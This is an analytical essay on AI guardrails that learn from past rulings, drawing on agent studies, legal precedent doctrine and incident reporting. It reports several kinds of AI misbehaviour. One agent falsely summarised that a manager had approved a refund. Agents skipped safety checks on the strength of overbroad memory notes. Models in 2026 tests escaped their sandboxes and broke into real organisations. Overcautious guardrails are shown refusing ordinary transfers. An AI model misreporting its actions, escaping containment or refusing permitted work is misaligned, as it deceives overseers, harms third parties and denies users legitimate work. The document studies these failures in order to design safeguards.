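| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate with the look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100% | 99.7% |

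The result for Qwen3.5-9B should worry a company most. The model made one violation in 192 runs with ordinary items, so it would probably have passed a safety test, but it made 45 with the look-alike. The smallest effects are less certain because Tian and colleagues show each model at the sampling setting where the effect was largest. At the one setting all the models shared, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B made no violations.

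Repeating a refused request makes a release more likely. When the cloud model sent the same request in ten fresh sessions, Nemotron-3.5 released the restricted item at least once in 75% of cases with the look-alike and 18% of cases without it.

### What the agent copies

Tian and colleagues suspected that the agent was repeating its own earlier action instead of checking the new item. To test this, they edited the session record to show the agent either skipping the look-alike or asking the user, then reran the model from the seventh item. The agent became more likely to take the same action on that item. All seven models in the main test did this with both edits. Editing an ordinary item to show a skip changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much.

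Nemotron-3.5 also wrongly approved a refund more often when the precedent was for a similar amount. In one test, it wrongly approved a restricted refund of $2,400 in 3% of runs with no precedent, 10% after correctly approving a refund of $210, and 58% after correctly approving one of $2,150. The amount had nothing to do with whether a manager had approved the refund. A single precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little to it.

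Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested and generally helped more than restating the rule. Labeling the items gives the agent the answer, so it isn't much of a remedy, but it shows that the mistake is in how the agent applies the rule to the item.

The agents' own summaries support the same conclusion. After approving the $2,400 refund, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that a manager had approved it, but the manager had approved only the earlier refund. When an ordinary item replaced the earlier refund, the same model detected that the approval was missing and asked the user. An auditor who relied on the agent's summary would therefore mistake the violation for an authorised payment.

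### Training on pairs

To fix the problem, the researchers trained the agents on queues that each contained a restricted item and a rightly released look-alike, in either order. Each queue also had a second version in which the restriction on the same record had been lifted. The agents learned to reproduce the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the problem barely affected.

On new examples of the same tasks, all eleven trained agents had safe rates of 99.9% or more. They still released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they hadn't become safe by refusing everything. On two kinds of task left out of training, the remedy worked for most agents but removed almost none of the effect in Nemotron-Cascade-2.

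The training needed the released look-alikes. Without them, the safe rate of one model, granite-4.2-8B, fell from 82% before any training to 42%. A log that contains only violations would also lack these examples. LiSA's local rules provide this kind of contrast in writing by separating similar cases that were decided differently.

### From one session to a case base

The models were small, with at most 36 billion parameters, and most of the tests ran with extended reasoning off. The main tasks also did not state the restriction. But the effect also appeared in a customer-service test with reasoning on and an explicit rule against reactivating certain phone lines. Nemotron-3.5 broke that rule 237 times in 384 runs after a correct reactivation, and 18 times after a different permitted change.

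A bigger difference from a case base is that the precedents were the agent's own actions from a few steps earlier. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the history so that someone else had handled the look-alike, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models, though this didn't carry over to a new kind of task. Models may therefore be less prone to this failure when the precedents are stored rulings by human reviewers.

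Past cases can still mislead a model in other ways. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a written policy, a borderline request, and three past cases nearly identical to it. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a holiday rental ran out after ten minutes. The past cases either clearly deserved approval, such as a rental with no running water, or clearly deserved denial. The researchers then changed the recorded outcomes.

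The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request. Without past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Recorded outcome | Beside cases that deserved approval | Beside cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

A close call is weaker than a clear approval and stronger than a clear denial, so correctly decided cases of either kind shouldn't settle it. Both kinds lowered DeepSeek's approval rate, to 40.0% when the close call was shown with correct approvals and 32.1% when it was shown with correct denials. The recorded outcomes drew the model towards the same decision, while comparing the facts drew it towards the opposite one. For example, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no water at all.

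Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes. Yao and colleagues detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or the two larger GPT models, but the facts moved all six Claude and GPT models away from the past cases. When a keyword search supplied correctly labelled cases, agreement with human annotators fell by 20 points for Opus 5.5 and 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The strongest models may therefore be too quick to distinguish precedents, rather than too quick to copy them. The policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, so the harm may be smaller on ordinary requests. Chen and Zhang found that precedents improved accuracy, but in their study the past outcomes determined the decision.

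Telling DeepSeek that the records might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the influence of the recorded outcomes only from 39 points to 22, so an instruction is a weak safeguard against a bad ruling.

A model can also drop a precedent's limits when writing it down. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of high-stakes tasks, such as payments, compared with under 1% without memory. Transcripts of the original exchange led to fewer unsafe actions than notes did, but still many. Keeping the full context helps, but the model also has to detect that the context has changed.

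### Reading real precedents

Experiments with court decisions test some of the same skills. *Silicon Formalism* reports that leading models tended to follow the law and disregard non-legal factors in experiments first designed for human judges. The main difficulty is therefore probably working out what a precedent decided, whether it applies and whether it still stands, rather than getting models to follow it.

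*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models could identify a case's holding, the legal ruling for which a later court cites it. Given a passage and five possible holdings, the best text-generating model chose correctly 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the correct holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these". Text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A guardrail would often face this situation, because many new requests have no real precedent and a search will return the nearest case anyway.

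Requiring a second model to agree before accepting an answer cut the best model's wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. It also raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Models are much better at listing differences between cases than at telling which ones matter. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 on pairs of trade-secret cases already coded as factors, and supplied CATO's hierarchy. Every model listed all the differences correctly, but the reasoning models identified the exact set of significant ones only 11% to 34% of the time. The score gave no credit for a partly correct set, but a guardrail that misses one decisive difference may still make the wrong decision. Reasoning before answering helped, since one version of Qwen3 scored 34% with it and its counterpart scored zero without it.

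Noticing that a court has overruled a precedent should be easier, since the court says so in the later opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of U.S. Supreme Court decisions and asked which cases those decisions overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of 236 questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 71%. When the researchers named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times.

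In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had models classify how later courts treated a precedent, based on short passages instead of whole opinions. The best model was right 79% of the time with five broad categories, but it recognised only 70% of the precedents that courts had invalidated.

Newer models may do better on these tests, but a related weakness remains. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models apply the version of a statute that governs a case. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models all did worse when the older version applied. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on those cases at low reasoning effort and 33% at maximum.

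### What to store with a ruling

If the record for Ruling 2 contains only "confidential file to outside accountants: permitted", the mistakes above are more likely. It should also include the deciding fact, how to check for that fact in a new request, and a similar case with the opposite outcome. Ruling 1 is a good choice for the similar case because the same transfer was refused there when no manager had approved it.

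| Field | Entry for ruling 2 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Permit |
| Deciding fact | A manager approved this file for this recipient |
| Check in a new request | Find an approval that names the new file and the new recipient |
| Contrasting case | Ruling 1: same factors without approval, refused |
| Standing | In force, but conflicts with ruling 3 |
| Source | Link to the original request and the reviewer's words |

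The check matters most, and if the company's approval system holds the answer, software should look it up and apply the rule directly. If the answer needs judgment, a model should assess the new request without seeing the past cases, so that their facts and outcomes can't sway it. Software can then compare that answer with the recorded reasons, as the reason model requires. Tian and colleagues tried something similar by having the same model judge each release again in a fresh context. This removed most of the effect in six of seven models, but it required an extra model call and made the agents ask users more often.

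The contrasting case may be more useful for training and testing a guardrail than for including with every request, since Yao and colleagues found that even correctly decided cases can distort a close call. The standing field shows whether a precedent still holds, so the model doesn't have to infer this from later rulings, and software can exclude overruled cases from the search. The search also needs to be able to return no precedent, in which case the request should be decided under the written rules or referred to a person.

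## How firmly a past decision should bind

A company that records whether each ruling is still in force also has to decide how easily reviewers may set one aside. Suppose ruling 2, which let a confidential file go to outside accountants because a manager had approved it, now looks like a mistake because managers approve nearly everything agents ask for. If any reviewer can drop the ruling, the same request may be allowed one day and refused the next, but if nobody can, the guardrail will keep letting files out based on approvals that mean very little.

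Firm precedent also affects how carefully people decide. *Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) models a decision-maker who rules on one case per period and can find the right answer only by investigating, which takes effort. If her rulings bind her later, she has more reason to investigate the early cases, and less reason as precedents accumulate. Binding precedent is worthwhile if the benefit of this early care outweighs the harm from mistakes that become binding. In a company the incentive may be weaker, because the engineer who made a ruling may have changed teams by the time anyone notices a mistake in it.

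### How an early mistake gets copied

A mistaken decision can last even when nobody has a duty to follow it. In an information cascade, people see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, so they copy those decisions and ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research on cascades and shows that they can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

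Suppose six reviewers decide, one after another, whether agents may use a certain file-transfer service. Before any checks, the service is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer runs her own check, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. She can see the earlier rulings but not the checks behind them, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, she goes with her own check. Two of the six checks come back "safe" and four come back "unsafe".

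| Order of the checks | Rulings |
|---|---|
| Safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | All six permit |
| Unsafe, unsafe, safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe | All six refuse |

In the first row, the first two reviewers permit the service because their checks indicate that it is safe. The third reviewer's check indicates that it is unsafe, but she can infer that the two earlier checks indicated the opposite. Her result cancels one of them, which leaves a 70% chance that the service is safe, so she permits it too. She would have permitted it whatever her result, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her ruling. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after. Yet the six checks together favour "unsafe" by odds of more than 5 to 1.

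Copying wastes most of what the reviewers know. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, a cascade settles on the right answer with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], where *p* is the accuracy of one check and people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. For checks that are 70% accurate, the probability is 75%, only five points better than one reviewer working alone. If everyone could see all the checks, the chance would approach 100% as more reviewers took part.

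In the file-transfer example the chance is 84%, because when a reviewer trusts her own check in a tie, her ruling shows later reviewers what she found. A little stubbornness therefore helps them. A slightly better-informed first reviewer can make their decisions worse. If everyone knows that her check is more accurate than theirs, they all copy her, and the case base fills with rulings that rest on one person's evidence. The Talmud says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority to guard against this. A company could have each reviewer record her own findings before she sees how anyone else ruled.

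### Whether written reasons stop the copying

Talley argued in *Precedential Cascades* that cascades among courts occur only under very restrictive conditions, partly because judges give reasons as well as verdicts, and a written opinion can pass on the information that copying loses. The file-transfer example supports him. If each ruling had recorded what the reviewer's check found, the fourth reviewer in the first row would have seen two "safe" results and one "unsafe". Her own "unsafe" result would have made the count two to two, and she would have refused, as would the fifth and sixth reviewers.

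This only works if later deciders read the reasons. *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Law, complains that courts in a series of disputes about insurance for physical damage cited the number of earlier decisions instead of their reasoning, and dismissed a court that disagreed as an outlier. The writer is attacking those rulings, so this is an accusation rather than a measurement. But a reviewer with forty incidents to decide faces the same temptation, and Yao and colleagues found that several language models also lean towards recorded outcomes.

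Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, are more pessimistic than Talley. In their model, each appeals court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. As decisions accumulate, the courts rely more on them and less on their own information. The paper's example is a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a basic provision of a law that courts had previously upheld.

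Daughety and Reinganum think that wrong cascades among courts can last a long time, because the agreement they produce keeps the mistake from being reviewed. In theory, a single piece of new public information can break a cascade, since everyone knows that it rests on little evidence. For appeals courts, that information would be a Supreme Court ruling. But somebody has to appeal first, and the Supreme Court seldom takes up a question on which the lower courts agree.

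Software that looks for contradictions in a case base has the same weakness. Six permissions for an unsafe service are consistent with each other, so a check for conflicts would pass them all. To catch such mistakes, a company has to re-examine some rulings that nobody disputes, preferably chosen at random.

### Two centuries of American opinions

If precedents constrain courts more as they accumulate, old legal systems should depart from past decisions less often than young ones. In *When Common Law Ages*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 3,976,542 American court opinions from 1800 to 2000.

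They measured how far each ruling displaced the cases it had cited. For each one, they collected the later cases that cited the ruling, its predecessors or both, and sorted them into three groups. If *i* later cases cite only the ruling, *j* cite the ruling and its predecessors, and *k* cite only the predecessors, the disruption index is

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

Suppose 50 later cases cite only the new ruling, 20 cite both the ruling and its predecessors, and 30 cite only the predecessors. The index is 0.3. It can range from −1, when later courts always cite the ruling together with its predecessors, to 1, when they no longer cite the predecessors. *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation, scores 0.03. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended it in public schools, scores 0.33, while the average for 1954 was about 0.1.

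Average disruption fell steeply in the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth. The main interruption was a brief rise in the federal courts around the 1870s, after the Civil War. Lee and colleagues still found the decline when they counted only citations from a ruling's first 20 years.

One explanation they offer is that judges who face so much case law may find it easier to follow precedent than to rethink it. The total number of published cases grew in proportion to the population raised to the power 1.74, so each doubling of the population went with about 3.3 times as many cases. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Over the whole two centuries, courts broke with precedent less where more cases had accumulated. In the data for 1937 to 2000, that link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the politics of the Supreme Court. Courts instead broke with precedent less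 when the justices were further apart ideologically, perhaps because lower courts found it harder to predict how the justices would treat a bold ruling.

These are correlations, and the index measures citations, not the content of the law. A falling score could also mean that courts had settled more questions well and had less to overturn. The clearest finding for designers of a precedent system is that U.S. Supreme Court decisions were on average more than three times as disruptive as those of the lower federal courts.

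A large number of rulings should be less of a problem for a guardrail than for a judge, since software can easily search a million of them. The links between rulings are a harder problem. *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences* (Yee, 2018) describes a toy model in which precedents are arranged in a circle, each with a score for how well it works. At every step someone challenges the lowest-scoring precedent, and the court gives it a new score at random. If nothing else changes, nearly all the precedents end up with high scores. But if each decision also changes the scores of the two neighbouring precedents, repairing a bad rule can spoil a good one beside it, and long quiet periods alternate with bursts of change. Real courts don't decide at random, but a company that overruled ruling 2 would still have to recheck every other ruling that treated a manager's approval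 as enough.

### How strictly courts bind themselves

From 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its own past decisions as binding, so only Parliament could correct them. In its Practice Statement of 1966, it announced that it would normally follow them but would depart from one when it appeared "right to do so". The statement warned against upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements that people had made under the old law, and stressed the need for certainty in criminal law. The UK Supreme Court, which took over that role in 2009, usually sits in a larger panel when it overrules itself.

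Some countries with codified law follow a looser doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*, under which a single decision doesn't bind anyone but a long series of similar decisions carries weight. Caputo suggests that the doctrine may be worth exploring for AI, and notes that the legal writer Robert Henry argued in 1929 that it might work better than stare decisis. It would keep one careless reviewer's decision from binding a guardrail. The guardrails by Kim and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues similarly wait for several confirmations before relying on a rule.

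A cascade defeats this protection, because copying produces the long series of rulings that the doctrine requires. The six permissions for the file-transfer service rest on only two checks. A company using *jurisprudence constante* would have to count only rulings whose reviewers had looked at the evidence themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court falls between these positions, and its justices disagree about what justifies overruling a precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", words that Caputo quotes. It considered how serious the earlier error was, how well the earlier decisions were reasoned, whether their rule had proved workable, how it had affected other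 areas of law, and whether people had relied on it in concrete ways.

The three dissenting justices replied that the majority "abandons stare decisis". They argued that a court needs a special reason to overrule a decision, beyond thinking it was wrong. A change in the facts or the surrounding law could be such a reason, but they found neither and said that only the Court's membership had changed.

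Both sides accepted that reliance matters but disagreed about what counts. The majority meant the kind found in property and contract law, where people plan precisely around a rule. It thought judges were poorly placed to assess broader claims about how access to abortion had shaped women's lives. The dissenters answered that for almost fifty years women had made choices about work, education and relationships on the understanding that they had a right to abortion. A company that tells its reviewers to "consider reliance" before overruling a past decision can expect similar arguments unless it also says whose reliance counts.

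### What people rely on when a guardrail changes

Courts worry about reliance partly because a new ruling normally applies to past conduct too. Someone who signed a contract under the old rule can't go back and sign a different one. A company, by contrast, can announce that a guardrail will change next Monday and not apply the change to earlier transfers. It can also update every session at once, so that two employees who make the same request on the same day get the same answer. Reliance, the strongest reason for courts to be cautious about changing a rule, is therefore a much weaker reason here.

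Some people still rely on past decisions. A user who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at a step the guardrail used to allow. Advance notice mostly solves this for employees, but it doesn't help people outside the company. Customers may have handed over their data because the company promised not to pass it on. If reviewers overrule the refusal to share that data, telling employees in advance doesn't keep the promise. This is a further reason to be more cautious about relaxing a refusal than about adding one.

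Changing a rule everywhere at once is also risky. When one appeals court adopts a bad rule, others may still be applying the old one, so people can compare the results. A company that updates every session at once loses that comparison, and any mistake in the new rule affects every session. The company could try the new rule on a small share of sessions first, though users would then get different treatment for a while.

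The change may also fail to reach every agent. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems that let agents store information between sessions. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let an agent release software after one person had reviewed it, and the new policy forbade that. They then asked each system an ordinary question and passed whatever it retrieved to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

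None of the five systems enforced the revocation in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. Sometimes it recorded the lapse but did not report it to the application, or reported it and returned the old policy anyway. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of the policies, without the labels that marked one as revoked, so they could not reliably tell which was current. Shen and colleagues recommend software that checks a record's status each time an agent reads it and withholds anything revoked. Until a company has such a check, its agents may keep following a precedent after it has been overruled.

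### Who should be able to overrule

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) turns the practice of common-law courts into rules that software can apply. The software first sets aside overruled cases. If binding precedents still conflict, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

Many apparent conflicts between past cases disappear once the software takes into account who decided each case and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with six relevant cases that support different outcomes. Two come from courts too junior to bind the one now deciding, and the highest court has overruled a third case, which leaves three to reconcile.

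Their earlier paper also covers decisions made *per incuriam*, in which a court overlooked a binding precedent. Another sitting of the same court may disregard such a decision, but lower courts must still follow it. Ruling 3 fits this description because the panel had not seen ruling 2 when it refused to send an approved confidential file. If panels bind one another and the guardrail ranks below them, as a lower court would, a later panel could ignore ruling 3 and return to ruling 2. The guardrail would have to keep refusing to send such files until a panel told it to stop.

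That does little harm when the oversight led to a refusal. But if a panel had overlooked an earlier refusal and granted permission, the guardrail would keep sending files under a ruling that software could already identify as an oversight. A company would do better to have the software send such conflicts straight to a panel and hold the files in the meantime.

If only a senior panel can overrule past decisions, it will depend on appeals to learn of lower-level reviewers' mistakes, as the highest courts do. Any reviewer could also be allowed to suspend a permission immediately on finding it dangerous, while only the panel could lift a refusal. Requiring more panel members than usual to consider lifting a refusal, as the UK Supreme Court does when asked to depart from its own past decisions, would make it harder for one persuasive manager to get a restriction removed.

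### Whether old rulings should lapse

Court precedents lose influence with age even when nobody overrules them. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, examined three databases, each with more than a hundred thousand citations, and found that citations to a precedent fall by a roughly constant ratio each year. If a precedent's yearly citations fell by a tenth each year, for example, they would halve in about six and a half years. But a guardrail that searches its past rulings will retrieve one about a long-retired model as readily as one from last week, unless the search takes account of dates.

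A company could give each ruling an expiry date. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes this for agents, each of which would have a named owner and stop on a set date unless renewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes periodic audits that revise the clauses governing an agent as its abilities and surroundings change. Nguyen and colleagues' VEPA system needs no expiry date because it withdraws a rule's authority when later feedback contradicts the rule. But this depends on feedback, and a refusal that works may produce none. An absence of incidents could mean that the danger has gone or that the rule is preventing it.

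Whether a new model is a reason to reopen a ruling depends on why the reviewer made the ruling. If she stopped agents from editing the payment system because an old model kept deleting the system's tests, the company should replay the incident in a test environment to see whether the new model does the same. If she refused to let a customer list be sent because the customers hadn't agreed to it, a better model is no reason to reopen the ruling.

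When a refusal lapses, the guardrail should send the next such request to a person instead of allowing it automatically. If 500 rulings are on record and each lasts a year, reviewers would have about ten renewals a week. That is manageable, but they may be tempted to renew everything without looking, which would make renewal another way of copying past decisions.

Careful renewal can also go wrong, because reviewers make mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a settled cascade in which there is a 10% chance that the right answer has just been redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it has changed. That possibility is enough to make the next person go back to her own evidence. The group then reverses its decision a little over 9% of the time, almost twice as often as the right answer changes. A company that lets one reviewer decide each renewal would therefore throw out some good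 rulings along with the bad. Several reviewers who each examined the facts before seeing the old outcome would make that mistake less often, and would have a better chance of noticing if the original ruling was only a copy of an earlier one.

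## Whether reported incidents represent the cases to come

Reviewers who re-examine an old ruling can check whether it was right for that incident. They also need to know whether the incident was typical, because the rule they drew from it will apply to many requests that nobody reported.

Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that a real dispute may mislead a judge who is making rules. Lawyers have usually thought that the dispute helps her make good rules, because she can see what a rule would do to actual people.

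### A vivid case taken as typical

A judge who makes a rule has to picture all the later cases it will cover. Schauer thinks the case in front of her distorts that picture, and he relies on psychological research about how people estimate what is common. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane overestimates the chance of another. People also start from the first example they meet and adjust too little, even when warned. The judge also has to decide the dispute, which draws her to whatever rule gives the right result for the parties in court.

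One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a powerful Alabama official used a libel suit to punish supporters of the civil rights movement. The U.S. Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel cases. Schauer doubts the same justices would have gone so far if someone had simply asked them to write a libel rule, and he notes that no other country adopted it in the next forty years. He admits his examples may themselves be unrepresentative.

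The reviewer who refused to send the customer list to a supplier faces the same risk. When she writes her rule, she will probably imagine more customer lists and suppliers, although most files that leave the company may be invoices and brochures.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Even a judge who weighed every case calmly would see an unrepresentative set of them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because the parties choose which ones to settle. Klerman and Lee explain Priest and Klein's model and review the evidence for it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025).

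The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the conduct was bad enough. Neither side knows exactly where the case lies, so each makes an estimate with some random error. They go to trial only if

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*,

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *C* is the two sides' total cost of a trial, *S* is their total cost of settling, and *J* is the damages.

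Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff expects a 50% chance of winning, and the defendant puts that chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the chances would be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. If a trial costs more than a settlement by 10% of the damages, the parties go to trial in the first case and settle the second, so judges see mainly close cases.

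Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, which later research has supported only modestly. The evidence for selection itself is much better. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and the others 23%. Someone who knew only the trials would think unfounded claims were more common than they are. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) report some contrary evidence from New York, where the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. Selection may have been weak there, though they show that models with selection can also fit the data.

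Nobody settles an AI incident in this way, so the model doesn't apply directly. An incident reaches a log because somebody noticed it, thought it mattered and had a reason to report it. Each of those steps can favour some incidents over others.

### Whether rules written in advance do better

Legislators react to striking events too, as Schauer concedes. Megan's Law, on notifying communities about sex offenders, is named after a murdered seven-year-old. Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, thinks short-lived sensations influence legislatures more than courts, because a legislature can take up any subject at once, while a court has to wait for a case. He also points out that people who write rules without a case in view fail to foresee how others will use them. For example, Congress passed a racketeering law to fight the mafia, and litigants later used it against anti-abortion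 protesters.

A concrete case can also improve reasoning. Rachlinski describes a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Fewer than a quarter get it right, but about three-quarters do when the same puzzle is about under-age drinkers in a bar. He concludes that neither way of making law is better in general.

Defenders of case-by-case rules add that later cases will correct a rule based on a skewed case. Schauer doubts this for two reasons. If people report only mistakes, even a very good rule's log will be full of failures, and reviewers may change a rule that needed no repair. A bad rule may escape correction if it is clear, because people who expect to lose under it don't go to court. Similarly, users who expect a guardrail to block an agent from sending a file may stop asking and send it themselves. Reading older cases, as Sherwin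 recommends, won't help with cases that never reached the record.

### Who reports AI incidents

Public databases collect incidents mostly from the news. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is a typical entry, with an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. That classification doesn't settle what the agent or its developer should have done.

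The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Because these laws concern serious harm and danger, the reports will almost never include cases where a guardrail wrongly blocked ordinary work.

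The duties are also hard to apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

An accusation may not lead to a public ruling. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and state officials would not say whether they were investigating (Fortune, 2026).

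### The agents that left their test environments

The best-known incidents of 2026 show how much chance affects what gets reported. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

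On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they try to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve hidden information. An outside contractor's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Mexico Business News reported that the earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed anything at the time,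 according to GovTech, so the incidents might still be unknown if OpenAI had not made its disclosure.

Anthropic was looking for the kind of failure that OpenAI had just described, so it's no surprise that the incidents resembled each other. The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. But Anthropic's search found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, and a single incident report can't provide a rate like that. The rate is probably a minimum, because the search missed the January incident.

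None of this is an adjudicated incident in the public record. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests.

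Even a fine might not produce an oversight rule, because the Commission would be deciding whether a company had managed its risks properly, not what an agent should do when it finds a way out. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, and Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One reviewer could rule that an agent must stop when its surroundings don't match its instructions, and another that the model did what it was asked and the testers should have checked the connection. A guardrail could enforce the first ruling, and testers could use the second as a checklist. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't settle how the model should have behaved.

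### How one-sided reports make rules too strict

A numerical example shows the effect of reporting only harm. Suppose a company's agents try to send five kinds of file outside the organisation, each kind 1,000 times a year, and the guardrail at first permits every transfer. People report every harmful transfer, but nobody reports a needless refusal or a transfer that went well. After five reports about one kind of file, the company sets the guardrail to refuse that kind.

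| File and recipient | Harmful transfers per 1,000 | Time until the company bans them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lists to suppliers | 100 | Under 3 weeks |
| Payroll files to accountants | 40 | About 6 weeks |
| Contracts to lawyers | 20 | 3 months |
| Invoices to clients | 10 | 6 months |
| Published reports to customers | 2 | 2½ years |

Suppose the company thinks one harmful transfer is as bad as 20 needless refusals. A ban is then worthwhile only if more than one request in 21, or 4.8%, would do harm. Only the ban on sending customer lists meets that threshold, but the guardrail refuses everything within two and a half years.

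| Rules | Harmful transfers a year | Needless refusals a year | Total cost, in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 172 | 0 | 3,440 |
| Refuse only customer lists | 72 | 900 | 2,340 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 4,828 | 4,828 |

The company ends up worse off than if it had no rules, even though every report it received was true, because the evidence against each ban is missing. This problem differs from the random errors that Kim and colleagues put into LiSA's feedback, which made some of the feedback wrong.

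Requiring more reports before each ban doesn't solve the problem. If the company waited for 58 reports, the number LiSA would need for a confidence score of 0.95, it would take almost six years to ban invoices. Waiting would also leave customer lists unprotected for seven months, though the other bans would still arrive in time.

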